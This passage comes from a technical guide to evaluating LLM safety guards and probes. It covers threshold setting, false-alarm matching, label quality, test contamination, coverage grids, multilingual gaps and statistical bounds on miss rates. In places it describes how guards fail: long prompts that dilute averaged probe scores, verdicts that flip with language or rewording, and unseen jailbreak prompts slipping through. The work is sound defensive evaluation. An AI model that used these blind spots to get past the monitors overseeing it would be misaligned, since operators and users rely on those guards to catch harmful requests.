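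That does not settle the matter in B's favour, because the operator can raise A's threshold, and A's F1 at the old setting gives no way to tell how much it would then catch. As with two versions of one guard, the operator has to set both to the same false-alarm rate and compare what they catch:

1. Collect harmless requests from the service's own traffic, perhaps 20,000, and put half aside.
2. Run each guard on the first 10,000 and set its threshold so that ten of them, or 0.1%, score above it.
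3. Check the false-alarm rate of each guard on the other 10,000.
4. Run both guards on the same harmful requests and compare their recall.

Someone should read the highest-scoring requests in the second step, since a few may be harmful. With only ten requests above the threshold, even one or two harmful ones would shift the threshold noticeably. If one guard gives a verdict but no score, the operator can measure its false-alarm rate and set the other guard's threshold to produce the same rate.

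The public test sets are too small to reliably measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.4%. ToxicChat has about 4,700 harmless prompts, so a rate of 0.1% is about five false alarms.

Changing the false-alarm rate at which guards are compared can reverse their ranking. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested guards that read a model's internals, using twelve groups of prompts designed to get past safeguards. The table gives results on Llama 3 for two of these guards: a simple probe, and MTK, which compares a request's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples.

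| Guard | AUROC | Caught at a 5% false-alarm target | Caught at a 1% false-alarm target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Simple probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK ranks prompts better overall and catches more at the looser target, but at the stricter target it catches less than half as much as the probe. None of the guards or models that read internals caught more than 41.6% on average at the 1% target, and an operator who needs 0.1% should expect a lower rate.

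The false-alarm rates also have to match closely. For one group of prompts on Llama 2, MTK's recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as its false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Two testers who both aimed for a false-alarm rate of "about 5%" could have reported very different recall.

### Thresholds that fail on other harmless text

The 1% threshold in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study worked poorly on other text, and Tehabsim and colleagues found the same problem across several guards. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions, and tested them on the harmless prompts in ToxicChat. MTK's false-alarm rate on ToxicChat ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the protected model. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of guard and model exceeded 5%.

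They had used only 200 Dolly prompts to set each threshold, so they calculated that chance could explain rates of up to about 9%. Most of the results were higher than that. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts worked better on the other, though not perfectly.

Correcting the threshold lowers recall. With a threshold set on Dolly, the simple probe on Llama 3 caught 88.0% of the harmful prompts but flagged 12.4% of the harmless ones in ToxicChat. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 68.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 3.0% of the harmless ones. A developer could truthfully report a recall of 88.0% and a false-alarm rate of about 5% on Dolly, but an operator serving real users would not get both.

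Guards for images have the same problem. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), thresholds set for 5% gave about 6% on new items from the same benchmark and 16.2% to 17.4% on a different one. Better-calibrated scores did not fix this.

Any guard looks good when the harmless test items are very easy. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) gives Llama Guard 3 8B an average false-alarm rate of 0.06% on requests from five collections covering mathematics, programming, science and general instructions. In Young's test, the same guard failed to allow 2.7% of the harmless prompts, about 45 times that rate. Harmless requests about sensitive subjects are harder still. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that the main probes it studied blocked most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones, and that a low false-alarm rate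 on another benchmark had not predicted this.

An operator can check for this problem before release. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a guard with one threshold for all its test sets, chosen to give the best F1 with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. The developers then work out the threshold that would have given a 1% false-alarm rate on each set. If these thresholds are close, the common threshold will probably work reasonably well on similar traffic. If they are far apart, some users will get many more false alarms than the average rate.

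### Whose definition of harm?

Every result so far depends on the labels being correct, but datasets often follow different policies. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) shows how much these differences matter. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can label an item safe, unsafe or controversial. Controversial items count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

| Qwen3Guard 8B, F1 on English prompts | Strict | Loose |
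|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Average of all seven test sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

Each mode fits the policies behind some of the datasets, so neither is simply better. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode scored higher on each dataset. An operator can't choose that way with live traffic, which isn't labeled by the dataset it resembles. With either mode used throughout, the average falls slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival guard.

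Even with a single policy, people and models disagree about individual items. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) gathered 32,460 items from nine public datasets and asked three models from different companies to relabel them under one list of 15 harms. The models disagreed on 12,327 items, or 38%, and human annotators decided those. The models had to agree on both whether an item was harmful and what kind of harm it involved, so many of the disagreements may have been only about the kind of harm.

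The other 62% kept the label that all three models had given. This saves a lot of work, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Yang's and Kohli's results showed. If all three miss a harmful item, the test will label it harmless and score any guard that also misses it as correct.

Some datasets also give each item several labels. WildGuard's labels record whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the assistant refused. *CourtGuard* (2026) warns that combining these labels into one verdict loses information. If a user makes a harmful request and the assistant declines, an input guard should block the request and an output guard should allow the response, so a single "unsafe" label is correct for the input guard and wrong for the output guard. Artificial Analysis avoided this problem by scoring only the label for the request.

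Wrong labels distort results most when the false-alarm limit is low. If five of the roughly 4,700 ToxicChat prompts labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect guard will flag them and appear to reach a 0.1% limit on false alarms. At a limit that strict, someone has to read every apparent false alarm before counting it.

### Guards that have seen the test before

Public test sets get into training data, sometimes by accident, and a guard may then score too high because it has memorised test items. *GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a popular guard had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts it had not seen. Memorisation may not fully explain the gap. The guard looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, and the unseen prompts, from JailbreakBench, are largely direct requests, which may be outside the guard's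 task.

Young treats prompts from the same source, JailbreakBench, as public and therefore possibly familiar to the guard. Whether an item is unseen depends on when the guard's developers collected their data, and they do not always disclose that date.

To get around this, Young wrote 145 new prompts, most of them designed to get past guards, and compared ten guards on these and on about 1,300 public ones. Nine of the guards were less accurate on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points. But comparing accuracy is misleading here, because more than a third of the public prompts were harmless and only ten of the new ones were. A guard that allows nearly everything would do much worse on the new set even if it had memorised nothing.

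Young's other totals let us estimate recall on the harmful prompts alone. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
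| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The fall is real and very large for the two guards with the best public scores. The other two lost little or no recall, and the change in the mix of prompts could explain the whole 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B. Young's recommendation to prefer guards with a small gap is risky because Llama Guard 3 8B had about the same recall on both sets but missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in each.

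Young acknowledges that the test cannot prove any guard trained on the public items. The new prompts were also subtler, so they may just be harder. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall of more than 50 points.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) explains the cause more clearly because its researchers trained the guards themselves. They built probes from 18 datasets and tested them in two ways. The usual test mixes all the datasets and holds back some items from each. The other holds back an entire dataset, so the probe never sees anything from that source during training. AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on the usual test.

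The probes had partly learned to recognise which dataset a prompt came from, which helps when one dataset is mostly harmful and another entirely harmless. A separate classifier could identify the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Removing exact duplicates from the training data would not have solved this, because no test item had leaked into training in either case.

Mo and colleagues also left some data sources out of training entirely. Llama Guard 3 8B then had an F1 of 90.5 on new items from the sources it was trained on and 66.1 on items from the sources left out. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 fell from 91.3 to 36.9, but its accuracy fell much less, from 89.0% to 81.5%. Some of the fall in F1 probably comes from harmful items being rarer in the left-out sources, one of which was ToxicChat.

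### Making the test repeatable

An operator will want to repeat the same test after every change to a guard, and software can make this routine. Red Hat, for example, uses the open-source platform EvalHub to test configurations of NeMo Guardrails. An EvalHub benchmark is a saved file that lists the datasets, the columns that hold the prompts and their labels, and the label values that mean "block" or "allow". The operator can then run the test with a single command that names the benchmark and a guard configuration.

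Red Hat tested the two guards from its earlier 13-prompt demonstration, text patterns and a trained classifier, on a benchmark of attempts to override a model's instructions or safeguards. On a laptop, the patterns took about a minute and the classifier took just under three minutes.

| Measure | Text patterns | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.1% | 88.9% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 16.5% | 82.3% |
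| Harmless prompts blocked | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Median delay | 13.7 ms | 45.2 ms |
| Average delay | 14.8 ms | 121.6 ms |
| Delay for the slowest 5% | over 20.7 ms | over 294 ms |

The classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds, so there is no need to match false-alarm rates here. But its false-alarm rate of 2.3% is still far above a 0.1% limit. The average delay is also not enough on its own, because half of the classifier's verdicts took 45 milliseconds or less, but a minority of slow ones raised the average to almost three times that.

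A repeatable test needs a fixed rule for answers that contain no verdict. EvalHub counts these errors separately and had one in each run, but other guards fail this way far more often. In Young's test, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The scoring program presumably couldn't find a verdict in the answers to the remaining 38%. In 11.1% of all its responses, the guard tried to help with the request instead of classifying it. Young warns that this can turn a guard into a source of harmful text, but a pipeline that uses only the verdict wouldn't show that text to the user. The missing verdicts matter more, because a pipeline that blocks prompts without a verdict (fails closed) would stop about 87% of those harmful prompts, while one that allows them (fails open) would stop only 50%.

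EvalHub's ready-made benchmark relies on public datasets, including one that Young also used, so a guard's training data may include some of the prompts. Operators can add other benchmarks in the same format. The most useful benchmark would contain requests from their own service, labelled under their own policy and never published. They should set part of it aside and never use that part for tuning, because each time someone adjusts a threshold after seeing the results, the guard fits that test a little better and the score becomes a less reliable guide to how the guard handles new requests.

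## Do the tests cover what the guard is meant to catch?

A guard can do well on a test and still miss every harmful request of a kind the test leaves out. Suppose a guard misses 5% of harmful requests in English and all of them in Turkish, but its developers test it only in English. If one in ten of the harmful requests it later receives is in Turkish and the rest are in English, its overall miss rate is 14.5%. A larger English test would estimate the 5% more precisely but still wouldn't detect the failures in Turkish.

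Accuracy is how often a guard is right on the items in a test. Coverage is how much of the range of harms, languages, formats and situations the guard is meant to handle is included in the test. The rule layer in Yang's study looked accurate on its developers' own test sets, but those results didn't show how badly it would do on cloud services.

### From a policy to a grid

An operator can find the gaps in a test by turning the written policy into a grid. For example, an online marketplace might have an assistant that answers questions and sends messages on behalf of sellers. Its fraud policy has four clauses, and the items the guard reads can vary in five other ways.

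| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Payment outside the site, fake reviews, posing as staff, stolen card details | 4 |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi | 3 |
| Length | Short, long | 2 |
| Turns | Single message, conversation | 2 |
| Format | Prose, table | 2 |
| Source | Text from the user, action by the agent | 2 |

The grid has 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 192 cells. A test with only single messages from users leaves 144 of them empty, however many messages it contains.

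Each cell needs both harmful and harmless items, which makes 384 groups. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) calculate that a test needs about 200 cases per language for an 80% chance of detecting that one language has a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. They recommend the same number in every cell a tester wants to compare, which comes to 76,800 items for this small grid.

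Tests of an output guard also need to include harmful answers to harmless requests. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found these cases to be a notable weakness of the best guard it examined.

### Testing pairs instead of every combination

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs that have many settings. They usually handle it with pairwise testing, which uses a small set of tests where every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) explains that if a fault depends on only two settings, at least one of these tests will trigger it.

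The marketplace grid has 92 such pairs, and the 12 tests below cover them all. Fewer than 12 tests would not be enough, because clause and language alone have 12 combinations and each test covers only one of them.

| Clause | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment outside the site | Short, single, prose, agent | Long, single, table, user | Short, conversation, table, user |
| Fake reviews | Long, single, prose, user | Short, conversation, prose, agent | Long, conversation, table, user |
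| Posing as staff | Short, conversation, table, user | Short, single, table, agent | Long, single, prose, agent |
| Stolen card details | Long, conversation, prose, agent | Long, conversation, table, user | Short, single, prose, agent |

With 200 harmful and 200 harmless items in each of these cells, the test needs 4,800 items instead of 76,800. In ordinary software, one test per combination can be enough, because a bug often appears every time the settings that cause it occur together. But a guard may miss only some of the items in a cell, so each cell needs many.

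Pairwise testing can skip important combinations of three or more values. None of the 12 cells contains a short Spanish message from a user, which is probably what Spanish speakers send most often. The operator should add common combinations like this by hand, along with any that would be especially harmful to miss. If the guard does badly in one cell, the operator can run more tests, changing one value at a time, to find out which value matters.

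Free tools can generate the list for larger grids. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) names several, including ACTS and PICT. Generating the list is harder when some combinations are impossible, for instance if the agent can send messages only in English. For a stricter test, an operator can cover every combination of three or four values. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents a framework for testing applications built on language models, found a full grid infeasible and used four-way combinations as one of its comparison methods.

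### Filling the cells

A functional test checks one behaviour at a time. HateCheck, a suite of short statements published in 2021, has separate groups for hateful statements without slurs, replies that quote hate to condemn it, and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed. According to Sabadin and colleagues, its developers tested four models with it. The models judged almost all of the harmless swearing correctly but only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

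Matched pairs put a harmful item beside a harmless one that looks as similar as possible, so a guard that reacts only to certain words will get one of them wrong. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old but innocent from an older sibling planning a surprise. A guard can tell these apart only if it also receives the conversation and some information about the sender, so a failure may come from the pipeline around it. The researchers know of no public dataset with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams.

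The harmless half of each pair matters in every language. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that only the harmful examples in the training data were translated at first, and the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. That guard would have scored very well on a test with only harmful Chinese prompts.

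Rewording an item without changing its meaning should not change a guard's verdict, but it often does. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on 50% of the items it had confidently called unsafe and 0.25% of those it had confidently called safe. Across the six guards in the study, the rate for items confidently called unsafe ranged from 36% to 75%. Several of these rates are round fractions, such as a half or three-quarters, so the unsafe group may have contained few items.

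A guard's verdict may change between two almost identical texts, even when the wording is the same. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, measured this by changing only the spacing in a user's request to an agent, which changed 12.7% of the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model used as a judge. When they reworded the requests in English in six ways, the share of verdicts that changed was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than with spacing alone for every general-purpose guard. The effect of rewording may be smaller than in *Guarding the Meaning* because only the request changed, while the action under review stayed the same.

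Harmless cases that resemble harmful ones are hard to write without knowing the subject. For the Gemini probes, cybersecurity experts put together a set of harmless questions that look like requests for help with an attack, such as how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge wrongly blocked 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and a far larger share of these questions.

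### The test sets for the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues used different sets of prompt types to train their probes, choose the thresholds and run the final test. The final test covered every type, including some that they had not used in the other two steps.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Threshold choice | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
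| Harmless: short security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: security conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful: conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmful: very long prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: known ways around safeguards | No | No | Yes |
| Harmful: rewritten by a model to avoid detection | No | No | Yes |

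The researchers used no prompt in more than one of the three stages, which were training, choosing thresholds and testing. When a kind of prompt appeared in all three, they varied its source. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google product and those for the later stages from another. They chose thresholds using non-coding prompts and tested on coding prompts. These differences reduce the risk of the inflated scores that *When Benchmarks Lie* found when training and test prompts came from the same sources.

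The very long prompts surround a request with code from public repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. Kramár and colleagues left them out of training mainly because of the expense. They did train one probe on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores over the whole prompt. It missed 13.7% of short harmful prompts and 99.1% of long ones. The difference is probably due to averaging, because the harmless tokens in a long prompt can outweigh the harmful ones. Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores +10, every other token scores −1, and the guard blocks any prompt with an average above 0. If the prompt contains 20 other tokens, its average is +4.5 and the guard blocks it. If the prompt has 900,000 tokens in total, its average is almost exactly −1 and the guard lets it through.

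Taking the highest score from any part of the prompt avoids this problem but can cause another. The probe in the second row of the table is the same kind of linear probe as in the first, but it takes the maximum of a running average instead of the overall average. The third row shows the probe the researchers selected, which takes the maximum over windows of ten tokens and weights the tokens within each window.

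| Guard | Short harmful missed | Long harmful missed | Harmful conversations missed | Long harmless blocked | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, overall average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

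None of the 16 probes and judges in the full comparison was best on every set. One probe caught every long harmful prompt but blocked 82% of the long harmless ones. The researchers could not have seen this problem when setting the threshold, because the data for that stage contained no long prompts. Using different data for setting the threshold and for testing is a good way to find out how a guard handles unfamiliar input, but an operator who expects long prompts should include some when setting the threshold for real use.

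The weak results on conversations may be partly due to the training data, which included only 41 harmful conversations, compared with 1,928 short harmful requests. Some of the test sets were also small. The paper lists 1,718 long harmful test prompts in one table, but according to its filtering notes, only 436 of the long prompts did not overlap with the training data. Most of the reported percentages fit a test set of 231 prompts, in which case the averaging probe caught two. Even with a test set that small, the drop in performance from short to long prompts is far too large to be chance.

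### Guards tested against 150 policies

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a test from published policies, much as an operator would build a grid. (PolyGuard, without the hyphen, is an unrelated guard.) They collected more than 150 policies from eight domains, including finance, law, education and social media. GPT-4o helped turn these into more than 1,000 rules in over 400 categories. For each rule, language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke it, and a further prompt changed each example just enough to make it harmless.

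The finished test has more than 100,000 statements, requests and conversations, an average of roughly 250 per category and 100 per rule. About half are harmless, so even a test this large would have only around 17 harmful items per rule in each format if the three formats had equal shares.

The table gives the share of harmful items that six of the 19 guards caught. The social media column covers messaging and posting platforms.

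| Guard | Social media | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 81.6% | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuard | 85.1% | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 78.1% | 75.6% | 55.7% | 33.1% | 90.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49.4% | 49.0% | 49.2% | 7.5% | 69.8% |
| Azure Content Safety | 12.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% |

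All six did much worse on code generation, which includes requests for insecure or biased code, than on cybersecurity, which includes malware and phishing. An operator who tested a guard only on cybersecurity might assume that it also handled code generation. Microsoft probably designed Azure's service for other harms, so its near-zero results are better evidence that it doesn't match these policies than that it is badly made.

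Results also varied a lot within a domain. On categories from Instagram's policy, the average F1 across all guards was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

A newer version of a guard can catch some risks better and others worse. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer guards in the same series cover more risks, and Llama Guard's average F1 on the Instagram categories did rise from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth. But on rules drawn from the European Union's AI Act, its recall fell from 53.4% in the second version to 3.8% in the fourth. An operator who relied on the second version for those rules would have lost almost all of that protection by upgrading to the fourth.

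They also found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion version, at 0.485 against 0.423. But the smaller guard still did no better than blocking at random half the time, which would score about 0.5 because half the items are harmful.

### Languages

Many guards miss more harm in some languages than in others. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its multilingual guard had a miss rate of 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi on a benchmark of 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The real gap may be larger, because the developers had used the guard's failures on this benchmark to start building new training data.

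Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, warn that guards will fail together on a language none of them can read, but give no measurements. Sabadin and colleagues tested five systems in 11 languages on HateCheck and its multilingual successor, using hateful statements that contain no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The last column below shows what two of the guards would both miss if their errors were independent within each language.

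| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B missed | PolyGuard missed | Both would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.06% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 15.9% | 10% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 40.0% | 31% |

An operator who tested this pair only in English would expect almost nothing to get past both guards, but in romanised Hindi nearly a third would, even without any further correlation between them. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so operators can't rely on a vendor's list of supported languages instead of testing.

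A larger model did not solve the problem either. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard was clearly better than the smallest version at telling hateful statements from harmless ones in nine languages, but about the same in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

A different kind of guard might help. An ordinary toxicity classifier missed only 18.6% of the romanised Hindi statements, although it also flagged 57.7% of the harmless ones. These harmless statements are meant to resemble hate speech, so it should flag a much smaller share of everyday messages.

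Measuring only false alarms would be misleading. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged fewer harmless statements in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but mainly because it flagged so little there. The three researchers run or advise a company that sells a different approach to detecting harm, so they have an interest in showing the weaknesses of existing guards. But the models and test cases are public, so anyone can repeat the work. A fairer objection is that the Qwen3Guard models and PolyGuard check requests to chatbots and were not built to moderate hate speech.

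Some difference between languages will appear by chance. If a guard has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and a tester tries 100 cases in each, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. Sabadin and colleagues recommend comparing the observed gap with the gap expected by chance. All the gaps they found in missed hate were larger than expected by chance.

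The language of a user's request can affect a guard's verdict on an agent's action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 1,220 agent actions and translated only the user's original request into five languages. Nemotron Nano 9B, a small model from NVIDIA, caught 54.0% of the harmful actions when the request was in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. Larger open models tended instead to block more harmless actions.

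The 1,220 actions came from only 58 requests, and some requests had a very large effect on the results. When the researchers translated one request for a Paris hotel into Turkish, a specialised guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the 26 actions that followed to blocking 92%. A group of 26 actions from one request is therefore closer to one test than to 26.

The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts in every language. It also gave the same verdicts on the original set when the researchers withheld the user's request. This benchmark therefore cannot test how well a guard uses the request, for instance to recognise that the user asked the agent to delete a file.

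Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports that guards gave different scores when given the same policy in English and in Farsi. An operator who writes policies in several languages should therefore add policy language to the grid as another dimension.

### What a grid cannot show

If the policy does not mention a harm, the grid has no cell for it, so the guard can pass every test without anyone checking whether it catches that harm. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, so their test may leave out harms specific to other regions.

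New kinds of input cause the same problem. When models could read only a few thousand tokens, nobody writing a grid had reason to include prompts of 900,000. Whenever a product starts accepting images or longer documents, or adds a new tool, the old grid may still be full even though nobody has tested the guard on the new input.

*RACC* (2026) proposes measuring coverage from a model's internal activations instead of a list written by hand. One of its measures counts how many pairs of safety-related concepts a set of tests activates together. This might reveal combinations that the testers overlooked, but the method's safety concepts come from an existing set of examples, so it could miss a harm that those examples lack.

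Some clauses also require a judgement that a guard cannot make, however much it is tested. Pakzad worked with policies that required assistants advising refugees to give accurate information. A guard that reads only text cannot determine whether an aid organisation exists or a law is still in force, and some guards approved answers they could not check. For these clauses, the operator has to give the guard a way to look up facts or send the answer to a person.

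Operators can find new languages, formats and lengths by reading a random sample of live traffic and noting whatever doesn't fit any cell. This works poorly for new harms, which are usually too rare to appear in a small sample. Complaints, incident reports and subject experts are more likely to reveal harms the policy left out.

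## How many tests does a claimed failure rate need?

A test with too few items can give a false picture of a guard, even if it covers every cell of a grid. A guard that misses 2% of harmful requests has a 13% chance of catching all of them in a test of 100. To support a claimed miss rate, an operator has to show that a guard with a higher rate would probably have done worse on the same test.

### When the guard misses nothing

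If a guard's true miss rate is p and the test items are independent, the chance that it misses none of n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit, U, is the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so U is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

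At 95% confidence, 299 tests without a miss support a claim that a guard's miss rate is below 1%, and 2,995 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. The 95% means that a guard with a miss rate of 1% or more would get through 299 tests without a miss at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a clean result would mislead. The paper is about tests of models, but the arithmetic is the same for guards.

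| True miss rate | Clean result in 250 tests | In 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 items. If a guard catches them all, the upper limit on its miss rate is 0.57%, or about one miss in 174. That limit is useful for common harms, but a guard that misses one request in 1,000 would also get a perfect score more than half the time.

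A single miss raises the number of tests needed by more than half:

| Misses found | Tests needed for "below 1%" | Tests needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The operator has to fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will overstate the guard's quality. If the operator repairs the guard after a miss, the repaired guard needs new tests, because rerunning the old ones doesn't count.

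The number of tests needed also grows when an operator makes several claims at once. With 12 cells in a grid and a 5% risk of error in each, the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be much higher than 5%. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% among the claims, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests for a similar problem. Each of the 12 cells then needs 546 tests without a failure to support "below 1%", instead of 299.

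### When there are some misses

The textbook margin of error, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for rare events. With no misses at all it gives a margin of zero. The exact interval, named after Clopper and Pearson, works for any count. If a guard misses k of n items, the two ends of its 95% interval satisfy:

- at the lower limit, the chance of k or more misses is 2.5%
- at the upper limit, the chance of k or fewer misses is 2.5%

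Software solves these equations quickly. For 4 events in 328 tests, the measured rate is 1.2% and the exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

In Yang's tests, the rule layer and the Opus judge missed the same 7 of 560 harmful actions, so the exact confidence interval for their joint miss rate is 0.5% to 2.6%. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives a prediction of 1.4%, which is well inside that interval, but the interval also includes rates almost twice as high. Haiku and Opus missed the same 29 actions, with an interval of 3.5% to 7.4%, so chance cannot explain the gap between their joint miss rate and the predicted 1.1%.

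On the 129 harmful actions from the rule layer's own benchmark, the rule layer and the judge never missed the same action, whichever judge Yang used. Zero shared misses in 129 gives a one-sided upper limit of 2.3% on the shared miss rate. The rule layer missed only eight of the actions, so the result depends on whether the judge caught those eight. If a judge misses 10% of harmful actions overall, independence predicts that it would also miss 10% of the ones the rule layer missed. If its miss rate on those were three times as high, at 30%, it would still have about a 6% chance of catching all eight. Yang therefore reports only a bound for these pairs.

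The same calculation applies to false alarms. For the 48 harmless requests in Chen's live test of COGNIT-Guard, the upper limit is about 6%.

### Near-duplicates count for less

All these formulas assume independent items, but testers often write ten or twenty versions of one request. If a guard catches the first version, it will probably catch the rest, so the extra versions add little information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

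design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of tests = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 2,995 tests provide as much information as about 1,576 independent ones. If none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.10%.

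Kaur warns that this is only an approximation, because the exact interval needs a whole number of independent tests. A better method is to model the variation between groups directly. The beta-binomial, a standard model of this kind, gives a limit of about 0.14% in this example. Both methods put the limit above 0.1%, so the operator can no longer claim a failure rate below that.

Repeated answers cause the same problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a harmful answer to 4 of 328 prompts, but testers had collected five answers to each prompt. Users receive individual answers, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not per answer. A report on a guard should therefore state whether it counts prompts, answers or conversations, and how many items share a template.

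Even a correctly calculated interval applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real misuse, and Kaur knows of no large public collection that would show this.

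### Looking for misses in live traffic

Operators would rather measure misses on their own traffic, but a harmful request that gets through looks like any other allowed request. If one allowed request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers have to read 300,000 to expect three harmful ones, and still have a 5% chance of finding none. Reading that many at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours.

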